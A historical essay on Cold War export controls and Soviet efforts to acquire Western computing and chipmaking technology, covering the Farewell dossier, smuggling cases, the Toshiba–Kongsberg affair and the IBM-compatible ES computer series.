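Before 1981, Weiss and a few colleagues suspected that the Soviet Union had an organised collection programme but couldn't prove it. Then French intelligence recruited Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated what Directorate T brought in, and code-named him Farewell. He photographed about 4,000 KGB documents, which named more than 200 Line X officers and summarised the programme's goals, successes and unfilled orders. President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about him in July 1981. The Soviet Union executed Vetrov in 1983.

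The Pentagon's 1985 report draws heavily on these papers. It names no author, but the CIA probably wrote it. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, sent someone a copy and remarked that "you may find the graphics and style familiar" (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*).

According to the report, collectors fulfilled more than 3,500 requests in 1976–80. They brought back over 30,000 pieces of one-of-a-kind hardware and over 400,000 documents. About half the hardware and a fifth of the documents helped improve Soviet military equipment.

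People who used this material gave different success rates. The Pentagon said the VPK's collectors met about a third of its requests each year, at least in part. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a 1987 panel study, says the collectors fully met half of the requests over the five years. Weiss gives Line X a success rate of two-thirds to three-quarters. These figures may be compatible, since collectors could fill an old request in a later year and Line X was only one of the collectors. But the rates are a poor measure of what the Soviet Union gained, because a request for one document counts as much as a request for a machine.

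The Pentagon's estimates imply that at most about 35 per cent of the items acquired each year were restricted, so the Academies panel's figure of about 70 per cent under export controls can't be true of everything collected. The Pentagon estimated that about 10,000 of the 100,000 documents collected each year were classified and that 10 to 20 per cent of the other 90,000 were under some other restriction, which makes at most 28,000 restricted documents. The total share reaches about 35 per cent only if all of the 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware collected each year were controlled too. The Pentagon did give a figure of 76 per cent, but only for the items that Soviet officials had judged most significant.

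Nearly everyone who reported these numbers had a reason to want them to be large. The Academies panel warned that the Soviet authors might have exaggerated their successes to please their superiors. The Pentagon conceded that Soviet managers tended to inflate the savings, but thought the estimates were still conservative because they seemed to leave out capital costs. The Reagan administration was pressing for tighter export controls, and the reports supported its case. The Pentagon also commissioned a separate study of what the losses had cost the West, but the panel found its method and conclusions unconvincing. The counts of machines are probably more reliable than the estimates of roubles saved, but outsiders couldn't check either of them.

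The agencies did agree that intelligence services played a large part. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, said that these services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. According to the 1985 report, Soviet and East European services obtained 60 to 70 per cent of everything collected under the VPK's programme, and about 90 per cent of the most significant items. The National Academies panel concluded that the KGB's successes were no argument for tightening controls on dual-use goods, because export controls do not stop espionage.

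Western governments used Vetrov's list in other ways. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the CIA's director, that the United States supply Line X with faulty versions of what it wanted. By his account, altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment. He also says that the West expelled or compromised about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and that Line X's European operations collapsed and never recovered. But Weiss was describing an operation that was partly his own, and a later National Academies panel saw evidence that Soviet collection as a whole had continued unabated from 1985 to 1990 (*Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology*, 1991).

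### Equipment by the dozen

The VPK's collectors mostly wanted one of each thing, to study or copy. A chip factory needs furnaces by the dozen. The Pentagon concluded that the Soviet Union had a separate programme for buying in quantity, run by the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services. Its 1985 report gives examples of what this programme acquired illegally in two consecutive years of the early 1970s:

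| Equipment | Use | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal pullers | Growing silicon crystals | 30 | 24 |
| Diffusion furnaces | Adding trace elements to wafers | 99 | 64 |
| Mask aligners | Positioning the circuit pattern on the wafer | 10 | – |
| Photorepeaters | Repeating the pattern across a mask | – | 3 |
| Pattern generators | Drawing the pattern | – | 3 |
| Epitaxial reactors | Growing thin crystal layers | – | 3 |
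| Circuit testers | Finding faulty chips | 3 | 1 |

Of these 240 machines, 217 (90 per cent) were crystal pullers and diffusion furnaces, and only four were testers. The list may be incomplete, but it fits the Pentagon's expectation in 1985 that the Soviet Union would next seek large quantities of test equipment.

In 1982 the CIA reported that hundreds of pieces of chipmaking equipment had been acquired over ten years. By 1985 the published total for roughly the same period was more than 2,500 major pieces, though the figure is given elsewhere in the same report as "several thousand". The increase probably came more from better information than from a sudden rise in smuggling. The 2,500 figure also includes equipment that CoCom didn't control, so it is not a count of diversions.

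The CIA claimed in 1982 that the acquired equipment and know-how, "if combined", could meet all the Soviet military's needs for high-quality microelectronics, or half of the country's total needs. That condition matters because machines from different makers do not by themselves make a production line, especially without what the Bucy group called keystone equipment.

Soviet officials relied heavily on private traders to get the equipment. These traders knew the industry and worked for a fee or commission. They found the goods, set up companies to buy them and arranged the shipping, while the Soviet side usually settled the terms in Moscow, where Western police couldn't follow. The Pentagon identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in diversions. The manufacturers rarely took part knowingly.

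### The VAX shipment of 1983

Richard Mueller, a West German, was the best known of these traders. He had worked for the Soviet bloc since the early 1970s and at one point had more than 75 companies in Western Europe and the United States. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least tens of millions of dollars.

In 1983 his front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought seven large VAX computers in the United States, with related hardware and software. The shipment became known for one model, the VAX 11/782 minicomputer. *Computer probe* (The Press, 1983) reported that the manufacturer, Digital Equipment, had apparently made the delivery to South Africa itself. If so, the first leg would have looked like an ordinary export.

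The cargo then went by sea to northern Europe. American officials told their West German colleagues about it one day before the Swedish container ship *Elgaren* was due in Hamburg for a seven-hour stop. According to Time's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg*, after the ship docked, a judge refused to issue a search warrant because there was too little evidence. Three appeal judges reversed the decision, and the authorities seized a computer before the ship sailed.

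More of the equipment turned up in Helsingborg, in southern Sweden, where police and customs officers were watching four crates. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*, the authorities stopped the shipment an hour before it was due to leave. The equipment was a general-purpose computer, although the newspaper wildly described it as "a complete US missile guiding system". The Pentagon thought the Soviet Union wanted the machines for designing chips, which was reason enough to stop them.

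Some of the equipment still reached the Soviet Union, according to the 1987 Academies panel, and Mueller was still wanted when the panel reported. The Defense Department received the VAXes that West Germany had seized. Tech Monitor reported that the department traded them to the Air Force for an old IBM computer, which it used to track export licences.

### Neutral states, allies and KoKo

Countries outside CoCom, such as South Africa and Sweden, were convenient for diverters because a sale to them aroused less suspicion than a sale to Moscow. But Hanson writes that companies in neutral countries such as Austria and Finland generally did not want to spoil their relations with the United States.

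Even so, the 1991 National Academies panel found that diversion through third countries continued in 1990. Many of these countries' governments lacked the money and technical skill to enforce controls, and some did not see the Soviet Union as much of a threat. Penalties were often too small to deter anyone, and re-export could be very profitable.

Smuggled goods also passed through CoCom member countries. In 1986 American investigators uncovered a shipment of computers and related equipment, worth tens of millions of dollars, that had gone through Belgium to a Turkish buyer in Austria. The authorities seized it in Austria, but investigators reported that some components had already reached the Soviet Union. A US customs official said smugglers made extensive use of the bridges between New York State and Canada (The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*).

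A $70,000 system for processing aerial and satellite photographs was smuggled through Britain to Soviet buyers. They later needed an upgrade and asked the American manufacturer, Comtal, to do it. Federal agents seized the system when it arrived back in California, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet computer device siezed on return to US* reported.

East European governments had their own networks. In the late 1970s a former intelligence officer from the region described how dummy companies in Western Europe had bought advanced computer and microelectronic technology. Most of the military information went to the Soviet Union, but the East Europeans also kept much of it for their own industries. The CIA believed that their computer industries could not have advanced as far as they had without illegal acquisitions.

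East Germany obtained much of its embargoed technology through Kommerzielle Koordinierung ("Commercial Coordination"), or KoKo, a secret trading organisation set up in 1966. Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski, an officer of the Stasi, the East German secret police, ran it. KoKo's main purpose was to earn Western currency, and by one estimate it brought in nearly 25 billion Deutschmarks by 1989, or about a billion a year. It also bought embargoed equipment for East Germany's microelectronics programme. Its 180 front companies and secret accounts gave it the Western business addresses and hard currency it most needed for these purchases.

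### Why enforcement lagged

The Hamburg seizure depended on a tip, a cooperative foreign government and an appeal court that worked fast, and customs officers seldom had all three. The 1987 National Academies panel thought officers had little chance of finding a diverted shipment once experienced smugglers had repackaged it. There were too few inspectors for the volume of trade, and spotting a mislabelled machine took technical skill. Most countries also had customs-free zones for goods in transit, where officers were reluctant to open sealed cargo without strong evidence.

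Gaps in the law also helped diverters. A Soviet-owned company registered in the United States could legally buy controlled equipment and study it there, and broke export law only if it sent the equipment or its technical data abroad without a licence. In 1982 there were more than 20 Soviet and East European companies in the country. A trader operating in several countries faced different laws and courts in each, and investigators had to follow him across borders. In December 1988 US customs arrested a man in Miami for allegedly trying to ship a single $1.1 million VAX to Bulgaria. The case had taken investigators through six American cities and eight foreign countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

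Companies could have helped more, because a salesman is better placed than a customs officer to notice a new customer whose purchases make no commercial sense. The 1987 panel found that governments had generally failed to ask companies for help. By 1991 the panel's successor thought that better licensing, stiffer penalties and more careful manufacturers had reduced direct illegal sales in the main CoCom countries. But diversion and legal purchases in third countries had become the most common ways for the Soviet Union to get Western technology.

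### The allegations against Toshiba Corporation

In August 1987 the CIA told White House and State Department officials that it had evidence linking Toshiba Corporation, the Japanese electronics company, to transfers of significant microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The Defense Intelligence Agency reviewed the same evidence separately and agreed. The allegation was separate from the case of Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary that had sold milling machines to the Soviet Union. Tokyo had just admitted that those sales broke CoCom's rules.

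*The Toshiba Case* (1990), an account by a CIA officer who worked on the case, calls the evidence "strong—but not conclusive". The accusation was damaging because Japan was opposing American sanctions by arguing that the parent company had not known about its subsidiary's sales. The Japanese government promised a full investigation and by October had denied any wrongdoing by Toshiba Corporation. The company also denied it, and its lobbyists fought the sanctions in Washington.

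The officer briefed a meeting of senior American officials on all the evidence. One attendee said Colin Powell left unconvinced and worried that the evidence was thin. Another said the United States had sent troops into countries with less evidence. A Defense Department official had already complained that the CIA should publish only what it could prove in court, a standard that intelligence about a secret sale will rarely meet.

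Tokyo's denial is weak evidence, since it had also rejected the charges about the milling machines more than once before accepting them. But the officer who vouched for the CIA's evidence also had to defend it, and Powell was not the only official who doubted it.

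## What happened in the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair?

Between 1981 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, secretly sold the Soviet Union eight machine tools for cutting ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computerised controllers for the four largest. American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to hear. The affair is good evidence of how CoCom's members enforced their rules, because police, judges and company lawyers all investigated it. Since the goods were machine tools, it does not show how well CoCom controlled computers or chips.

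### Nine axes and a propeller

A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating tool. An axis is one direction in which the machine can move or turn the tool or the metal. Three axes at right angles can bring the tip of the tool to any point on the metal, and two more let the machine tilt the tool as it cuts. A propeller blade twists and curves along its length, so a machine needs all five axes moving at once to follow the surface closely. A tool held at a fixed angle would leave ridges that someone had to grind away by hand.

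Toshiba Machine's MBP-110 had nine axes because it combined two five-axis units that shared one axis, according to the Tokyo District Court's judgment in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988). The additional axes saved time by letting two tools work on the same propeller, but they probably did not let the machine cut shapes that a five-axis machine could not. Each machine was two storeys high, weighed 100 to 120 tonnes and could cut propellers up to 11 metres across.

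Precision matters because a smooth, accurately shaped propeller blade can reduce two kinds of noise. One comes from bubbles that form when the blades change the water pressure, and the other comes from the blades cutting through the disturbed water behind the hull.

At the time, CoCom's members could sell the Soviet bloc a controller that moved no more than two axes at once and was not a programmable computer. A three-axis controller needed special permission.

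### The French precedent

Toshiba Machine began exporting to the Soviet Union and Romania in 1975 to replace orders it had lost after the oil shock. In the mid-1970s, Soviet buyers asked it for advanced milling machines. It refused, then saw a French rival, Ratier-Forest, apparently fill the order. When the Soviet buyers returned in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told the export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business", according to Time.

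This account of the company's motive comes from lawyers hired by its parent, Toshiba Corporation, which had good reason to show that someone else had broken the rules first. But Norwegian evidence supports the claim about the French sales. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for a Norwegian defence institute, reports that Kongsberg sold programmable controllers for Ratier-Forest's five-axis machines between 1974 and 1976. Buyers included the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad and another in Kiev, and most of the machines were for making ship propellers, propeller models and turbine blades.

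Other governments knew about the French sales. At a CoCom working group in 1976, France explained that it had not submitted them because it disagreed with the American and British view that the embargo covered the whole package. Toshiba Machine's staff visited the Baltic shipyard, and The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* reported that they later described seeing a French machine there cutting a "very twisted propeller" of the kind suited to quiet submarines. They offered this as a justification after the police had caught them, long after the company had signed its own contract.

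### The sale

In late 1979 or early 1980 (accounts differ), a Soviet trade organisation called Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, but its own trade with Vietnam was already attracting attention from export officials, so C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, took over as the exporter.

The Soviet side insisted on controllers from Kongsberg, which had recently won a large Soviet order. Kongsberg's computer division had lost money for years and was threatened with closure. Many of its engineers also thought CoCom's rules existed mainly to protect American industry.

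The parties signed their main contracts in April 1981. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts the price of the four nine-axis machines at $17.4 million, and Wicken puts Kongsberg's share at about $2 million. Toshiba Machine also agreed to provide service and spare parts for five years.

Both companies then lied to their governments. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a two-axis model, the TDP 70/110, to help an electric power utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norway's trade ministry that its controllers could handle only two axes. The machines left Japan in simplified form, and Kongsberg's staff restored their full capability in Leningrad. When Soviet officials visited the Japanese factory, engineers showed them the simple functions during working hours and the rest after everyone else had gone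 home.

At least two of the machines were working at the Baltic shipyard by December 1983. Soviet engineers complained about the machines, so in the summer of 1984 Toshiba Machine sent 12 replacement cutter heads and revised software. The company also sold the Soviet Union four smaller, five-axis machines for $10.7 million, without Kongsberg's help. It called these "drilling machines", and all four were running by late 1984.

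These machines were harder to control than supercomputers, the National Academies subpanel's standard example of a "high-walls" product, though in theory they should have been as easy. Toshiba Machine did not need to smuggle them, because customs officers in Japan and Norway could not check what such equipment could do. The judges found that MITI's officials generally assumed applications were true and trusted a big trading company. The machines needed servicing, but this gave the West no leverage because the supplier was willing to provide it.

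### How the sale came to light

Kazuo Kumagai, who had run Wako Koeki's Moscow office, wrote to CoCom about the sale in December 1985, after the company dismissed him. Japanese officials said he had first demanded money to keep quiet. Pentagon officials said they had instead worked out the sale from a series of clues, according to Wrubel's law review article *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989). The letter and the clues could both have revealed the sale.

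The public scandal began in 1987, but American diplomats had raised the matter well before then. The chronology in *The Toshiba Case*, the CIA officer's account, runs as follows:

- **Early to mid-1986:** The United States makes a formal complaint to Japan, based on its first intelligence about the machine tools. Japan denies the allegations.
- **December 1986:** Fred Iklé, a senior Defense Department official, tries again with better intelligence. Tokyo rejects the complaint, using information that Toshiba has supplied.
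- **January 1987:** American officials announce their evidence at a high-level CoCom meeting in Paris.
- **February–March 1987:** Norway begins a serious investigation. Japan denies involvement again.
- **April 1987:** Japan opens its own investigation after reports appear in the American press.
- **May–July 1987:** Japan admits that the sales broke CoCom's rules.

Officials in Washington also had doubts at first. A senior Defense Department official said that he knew Kongsberg and that it was clean, until the CIA showed him its evidence. State Department officials wanted to move quickly and left their own Japan desk out of the first briefings to Tokyo.

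MITI investigated the case in 1986 without success. Toshiba Machine's executives kept to their account while employees burned documents in the factory's furnaces. Only the police got the truth from them, after raiding 14 offices and homes linked to the company on 30 April 1987 and questioning one employee for 22 days. Japan's admission came about six years after the company signed the contract.

### What the Norwegian police found

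Norwegian police then examined Kongsberg's other sales to the Soviet Union. In October 1987 they reported that 112 of the 141 controllers it had sold there since 1974 had broken CoCom's rules. Kongsberg had supplied these to Western toolmakers, which sent them to the Soviet Union in their machines. The police suspected that Toshiba Machine and firms in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain had broken the rules by re-exporting them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, all the governments except West Germany's had ignored Norwegian requests for help. The police also found that officials in Norway's trade ministry had destroyed important documents about the sales.

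The total of 112 makes the trade look more dangerous than it probably was. The 29 controllers that passed match the number of two-axis models in Wicken's breakdown, so the police seem to have counted everything else as a violation. The 112 would then include 32 controllers sold before CoCom clarified its rules in 1976, for which the police thought Kongsberg was not to blame, and 55 three-axis controllers that Norway could have licensed if Kongsberg had asked.

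Wicken considers 17 of the controllers serious. Three were programmable models for an energy-equipment plant at Volgodonsk, and the other 14 could move five or nine axes at once. Ten of those 14 went to the Soviet Union on French machines in the early 1980s, so the French trade had continued after the 1970s.

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

Some American politicians claimed that the machines alone had cut the submarines' noise to a twentieth of its earlier level. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that NATO could hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away before the sale, but from only 10 miles away after it.

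The dates fit this claim poorly. The table sets Wicken's dates for new classes of Soviet submarine beside the arrival of Western machines.

| Year | Western propeller machines | New submarine classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–76 | French five-axis machines supplied | – |
| 1981 | Contract for nine-axis machines | Oscar |
| 1982 | – | Kilo |
| 1983 | First nine-axis machines working by December | Typhoon |
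| 1984 | All five-axis Toshiba machines working by late in the year | Sierra |
| 1985 | – | Mike, Akula, Delta IV |

In 1985 Norway's chief of defence named the Oscar, Typhoon, Sierra and Akula classes as quieter than older submarines. The Oscar appeared about two years before any of Toshiba Machine's equipment was running, and the Typhoon appeared no later than the year the equipment started running. The dates are even harder to square with the equipment having made these submarines quieter if the Soviets used the five-axis machines for submarines and the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers, as Wrubel reports American officials later believed. But a shipyard can put a new propeller on an old submarine, so the dates do not rule out some effect.

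Soviet submarines had also been getting quieter for a long time. Norway's military research institute estimated that their noise had halved every three years since the late 1960s. At that rate, a twentyfold reduction takes about 13 years (3 × log₂ 20 ≈ 13). In the three years or so between the first installation and the scandal, the existing trend would have roughly halved the noise without Toshiba Machine's help. The institute had a reason to play down the damage, since it worked for a government whose own company was in trouble, but American naval officers gave a similar account. Vice Admiral Bruce DeMars called the recent Soviet gains "more evolutionary than revolutionary".

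Propellers are also only one source of a submarine's noise, along with engines, pumps and water flowing past the hull. Wicken thinks machinery was the main source in nuclear submarines, since diesel boats, whose engines are easier to insulate, had become very hard to detect.

John Lehman, the US navy secretary, put much of the blame on John Walker, an American navy man whose spy ring had sold secrets to Moscow for 17 years. The ring revealed how well the United States could track Soviet submarines, which gave Moscow a strong reason to make them quieter. The machine tools could also have helped, since in Wrubel's account Walker's information first led the Soviet Union to look for better ones.

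The most convincing case against Toshiba Machine is that its machines helped the Soviet Union make quiet propellers in larger numbers, which Norwegian officials concluded was their main effect. Soviet scientists had published important work on quiet propellers by 1974, and Norwegian and apparently American experts agreed that Soviet craftsmen could finish a good one by hand. American yards still did much of this work manually too. But finishing by hand was slow, and the Soviet Union had about 300 submarines. An increase in output fits the dates better than a sudden breakthrough does, and it fits a machine designed to use two tools at once.

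After Toshiba's lawyers pointed to the French machines, an American government source replied that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in" (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*). By March 1988, however, American authorities had made conflicting statements about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale, and the measurements that could settle the question were secret.

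Estimates of the damage were equally inconsistent. The Pentagon said at one point that undoing it would cost at least $1 billion. One Pentagon official put the cost at $25–30 billion over 15 to 20 years, and thought the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development. King's College London found claims as high as $100 billion. The large figures seem to measure what the United States would have to spend to counter quieter submarines, whatever had made them quieter. According to the CIA officer, many people in the Defense Department were also using the intelligence to argue for sharp increases in spending on submarines and anti-submarine warfare.

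### Light sentences, heavy losses

Japanese prosecutors could not charge anyone with selling the machines, because the three-year time limit had expired. Instead, they charged Toshiba Machine and two executives over the 1984 cutter heads and software. On 22 March 1988 the court fined the company 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave the executives suspended sentences of ten months and a year (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*). The fine was less than 0.1 per cent of the price of the nine-axis machines. The judges saw no proof that the deal had harmed international peace and security, but the charges concerned parts and software, so they had no reason to examine the effect on submarines.

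Norwegian prosecutors had even fewer legal options. Breaking CoCom's rules was not in itself a crime in Norway, and the two-year limit for prosecuting export offences ran out in June 1987. They could still charge people with giving the trade ministry false information, and had charged three by October.

Commercial penalties cost the companies far more. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, a penalty King's College London values at over $100 million. Japan also barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools there for three months. Toshiba Corporation's chairman and president both resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and ended its business with the Warsaw Pact.

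Congress wanted to go further, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from the whole Toshiba group and from Kongsberg for two to five years. Members of Congress also smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Toshiba Corporation stood to lose at least $2.3 billion a year in American sales, about 80 times what its subsidiary had charged for all eight machines. The corporation said it had known nothing about the machines, but the CIA's separate allegations about microelectronics made this harder to believe.

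The Reagan administration opposed the ban. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) argued that Japan and Norway would have less reason to cooperate if the United States punished their companies anyway, and that other countries might retaliate. American businesses that relied on Toshiba's parts also lobbied against the ban. Apple, for example, had no other supplier for one of its printers.

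The trade act that Congress passed in August 1988 was much milder. For three years, it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and government purchases from the parent company. Reagan signed the bill, although Japan's government had still called the sanctions "deplorable" and said it would ask him for a veto, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba* reported.

### The new controls

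Japan and Norway changed their laws to close the gaps that had protected the sellers. From September 1987, Japan's maximum prison term for export violations and its time limit for prosecuting them both rose from three years to five. The government could now bar a violator from exporting for three years instead of one. Norway's government announced a law that would extend its time limit from two years to ten, cover services and technology as well as goods, and allow prosecutors to charge accomplices and people who had been negligent.

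MITI also hired more people to check licences, and planned to go from 40 at the time of the scandal to 103 by the end of 1988. Exporters now had to submit their original contracts, which made it harder to describe one machine to the customer and another to the ministry. Prosecutors took on smaller cases too. In 1988 they settled one against a trading company that had sent computer memory to China labelled as its travelling employees' personal belongings (National Academies). The firm paid a 200,000 yen fine.

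But MITI, whose main job was to promote trade, still ran the system. The new law provided for MITI to consult the Foreign Ministry on security cases, yet a senior Foreign Ministry official said that whether MITI did so was "entirely up to them". The US government wanted Japan's agencies to argue over licences, as American agencies did.

Japanese exports to the Soviet Union had fallen by about 20 per cent by March 1988. A Japanese trade official told The Christian Science Monitor that companies were worried less about leaking technology than about the American reaction (*Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc*). The United States accounted for about 38 per cent of Japan's trade and the Soviet Union for 1.3 per cent.

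## Was it the controls or the Soviet system that kept the bloc behind?

Both did, but the evidence does not show how much each contributed. Soviet buyers and spies brought home thousands of pieces of Western chipmaking equipment and Soviet computers still lagged, so a lack of access cannot fully explain the lag. But Soviet chip factories were short of tools that CoCom's members refused to sell. The controls and the Soviet system both affected the ES series, a family of computers that the Soviet Union and its allies designed to run the same programs as IBM's. ES stands for "Unified System" in Russian, and many sources call the series Ryad, or "row".

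### The decision to follow IBM

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a range of computers of different sizes and prices that could all run the same programs. Most Soviet computers could not run each other's programs. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), even two machines of the same model were rarely identical, so a program written at one site could be useless at another. Customers had to write much of their own software.

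Soviet planners also wanted a family of compatible computers, and the 1966 economic plan called for a pilot project. They first approached Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow, which had designed some of the best Soviet computers, but it showed little interest. On 27 January 1967 a commission under the academician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended adopting System/360's architecture, meaning its instructions, data formats and other features programmers rely on. *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, published by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum and written by Viktor Przhijalkovskiy, chief designer of the ES series from 1977 to 1990, is the source for this account. A government resolution that December assigned the first machines to institutes in Minsk, Yerevan and Moscow. Five East European countries then joined. Przhijalkovskiy recalls that their interest was growing, while the CIA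 described them as reluctant.

Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reported that a senior Soviet official had leaked the decision about ten years earlier, which would be within months of IBM's announcement. This is hard to reconcile with the designers' accounts, in which the argument over the architecture lasted until the end of 1969.

The main argument for IBM's architecture was software. In September 1969 Dorodnitsyn told officials that the Soviet stock of programs was about equal to the American stock of 1960. A compatible machine could use the huge library that IBM and its customers had already written. Researchers at the Academy of Sciences found that System/360 programs needed only a third to two-thirds as much memory as similar programs for two leading Soviet computers. A common standard would also let factories in six countries make disks, tapes and printers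 that worked together.

IBM's design was also unusually easy to study. Vladimir Levin, who led the pilot project, says in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals. He also argues that nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to write comparable system software.

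Some Soviet designers objected to copying an American company because they thought it degrading. According to Levin's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, Lebedev objected because he thought large and small computers solved different kinds of problems, so nobody would need to move programs between them. Other designers doubted that they could reproduce the architecture under an embargo, without reliable access to IBM's documents.

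In August and September 1969, B. I. Rameev made the last challenge to the choice of IBM's architecture. He had designed the Ural computers, the closest thing the Soviet Union had to a family of compatible machines, and he wanted to switch to related designs from Britain's ICL and West Germany's Siemens. Those designs were already available in the Soviet Union, and both companies were willing to help. Mikhail Sulim, the deputy minister who had started the project, supported him. Their opponents replied that a great deal of work had already been done and that IBM had better software, which Soviet buyers could get despite the embargo. That December the minister and his advisers kept the IBM architecture, and Rameev and Sulim left the project.

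Levin thinks people have exaggerated this quarrel, because the rival systems were so alike. He says the government considered buying licences from ICL and Siemens but did not provide the foreign currency in time, and that political conflicts made any Western partner unreliable. American pressure had already stopped ICL's attempt to win the Soviet market in 1968, which probably weakened Rameev's case.

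Sulim later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". Cappiello, who quotes him, argues that the 1967 decision crippled original Soviet research and tied the country's progress to its adversaries. That overstates the effect on supercomputers, which Soviet institutes kept designing themselves. For ordinary computers, the older Soviet machines were not an impressive alternative. The Minsk-32, perhaps the most common data-processing model, ran for an average of 20 hours between failures, while American machines could run for several hundred.

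### How to duplicate a computer

The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) describes how Soviet and East European engineers used functional duplication, running IBM's software on their own hardware.

1. They collected the specifications. IBM's documents, both public and proprietary, helped them more than the IBM computers they managed to acquire.
2. They designed circuits that could carry out IBM's instructions using parts their own factories could make. IBM had built the 360 from hybrid circuits, which combine separate components in one small package. The ES designers used integrated circuits, so the insides were quite different. No ES computer exactly matched any IBM model in its arithmetic and storage.
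3. They wrote new microprograms, the stored sequences of small steps by which a processor carries out each instruction. IBM's own were practically useless to them because their circuits ran at different speeds. There is some evidence that the designers of the ES-1020, the first of the series to pass its tests, tried to use IBM's anyway, which may be why early machines failed.
4. They adapted IBM's operating systems, which manage a computer's memory, disks and programs. They kept the commands and messages in English, and some computer operators had to work with a dictionary.
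5. They built the disk drives, tape drives and printers, and trained people to use the system.

An obvious test of the ES computers is whether they could run IBM programs without changes. East German engineers loaded an unmodified IBM operating system onto their ES-1040, and it worked. But Hungarian engineers tried to run an IBM program on an ES-1020 and failed.

The Soviet Union and its partners had chosen IBM mainly for its ready software, but Western experts judged that they took about as long to duplicate the operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. Engineers had to fix many small mismatches between IBM's hardware and their own, and young programmers disliked the tedious work. Soviet teams also had little experience of testing large programs, a skill they could not learn from manuals.

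*The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in an American computing journal, calls the series "effectively a reverse engineering" of System/360. Levin denies direct copying and says the designers adopted a world standard and did their own engineering. Both descriptions seem fair, since the engineers reproduced System/360's behaviour but designed much of the hardware themselves.

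### The ES-1020

Engineers in Minsk built a prototype of the ES-1020 in 1970, and it passed its tests in 1971. It performed about 20,000 operations a second and had 64 to 256 kilobytes of memory. The first customers reportedly received machines in early 1972, but the Minsk plant then redesigned the computer. By mid-1973 it was probably in limited production, and factories had built perhaps several dozen.

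The CIA estimated that it cost about 600,000 roubles, nearly twice the 320,000 roubles for a Minsk-32 with roughly the same computing power. The next model up, the ES-1030, cost about 900,000 roubles, or $1.24 million at the official exchange rate. That was five times the price of its IBM counterpart, although official rates were a poor guide to real costs.

Soviet statements suggested a target of 3,000 to 5,000 ES computers a year by 1975. The CIA estimated that 3,000 of the simplest type would need 50–60 million integrated circuits. Total Soviet output of these circuits in 1972 was 30–40 million, enough for about 1,500 to 2,400 machines if they had all gone to ES computers. But weapons makers had high priority for the best chips. The CIA therefore expected a few hundred ES machines in 1975, while the Minsk plant went on making the obsolete Minsk-32.

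The chip shortage was only one problem. By 1973 the programme was at least three years late, and the CIA blamed poor coordination above all. Institutes duplicated each other's research, and no single authority could stop them. The member countries had also agreed to let Soviet military inspectors supervise the design of all the Soviet ES machines. Przhijalkovskiy thinks this made civilian customers pay for heavy construction and testing they did not need, since the Defence Ministry bought no more than a fifth of the machines. Levin disagrees and thinks military standards made the machines better.

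The larger ES-1050 shows how following Western publications could lead Soviet designers astray. They mounted its chips on circuit boards with 12 layers of wiring, when American designers rarely used more than four for the same job. Western articles had praised multilayer boards, and the CIA suspected that Soviet engineers had missed that American firms later lost enthusiasm for them after finding how many came out faulty. The chips also ran very hot. Some ES-1050s reportedly sat idle or barely worked for long periods after installation.

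### How to copy a chip

Engineers copying a computer can substitute parts as long as the programs still run. They have less freedom with a chip. They can strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer and redraw the circuit, but the drawing does not show how hot the furnace was, how long the wafer stayed in it or how pure the chemicals were. They have to work out a manufacturing process that produces the same result, then raise the yield, the share of finished chips that work, until the chip is cheap enough to use.

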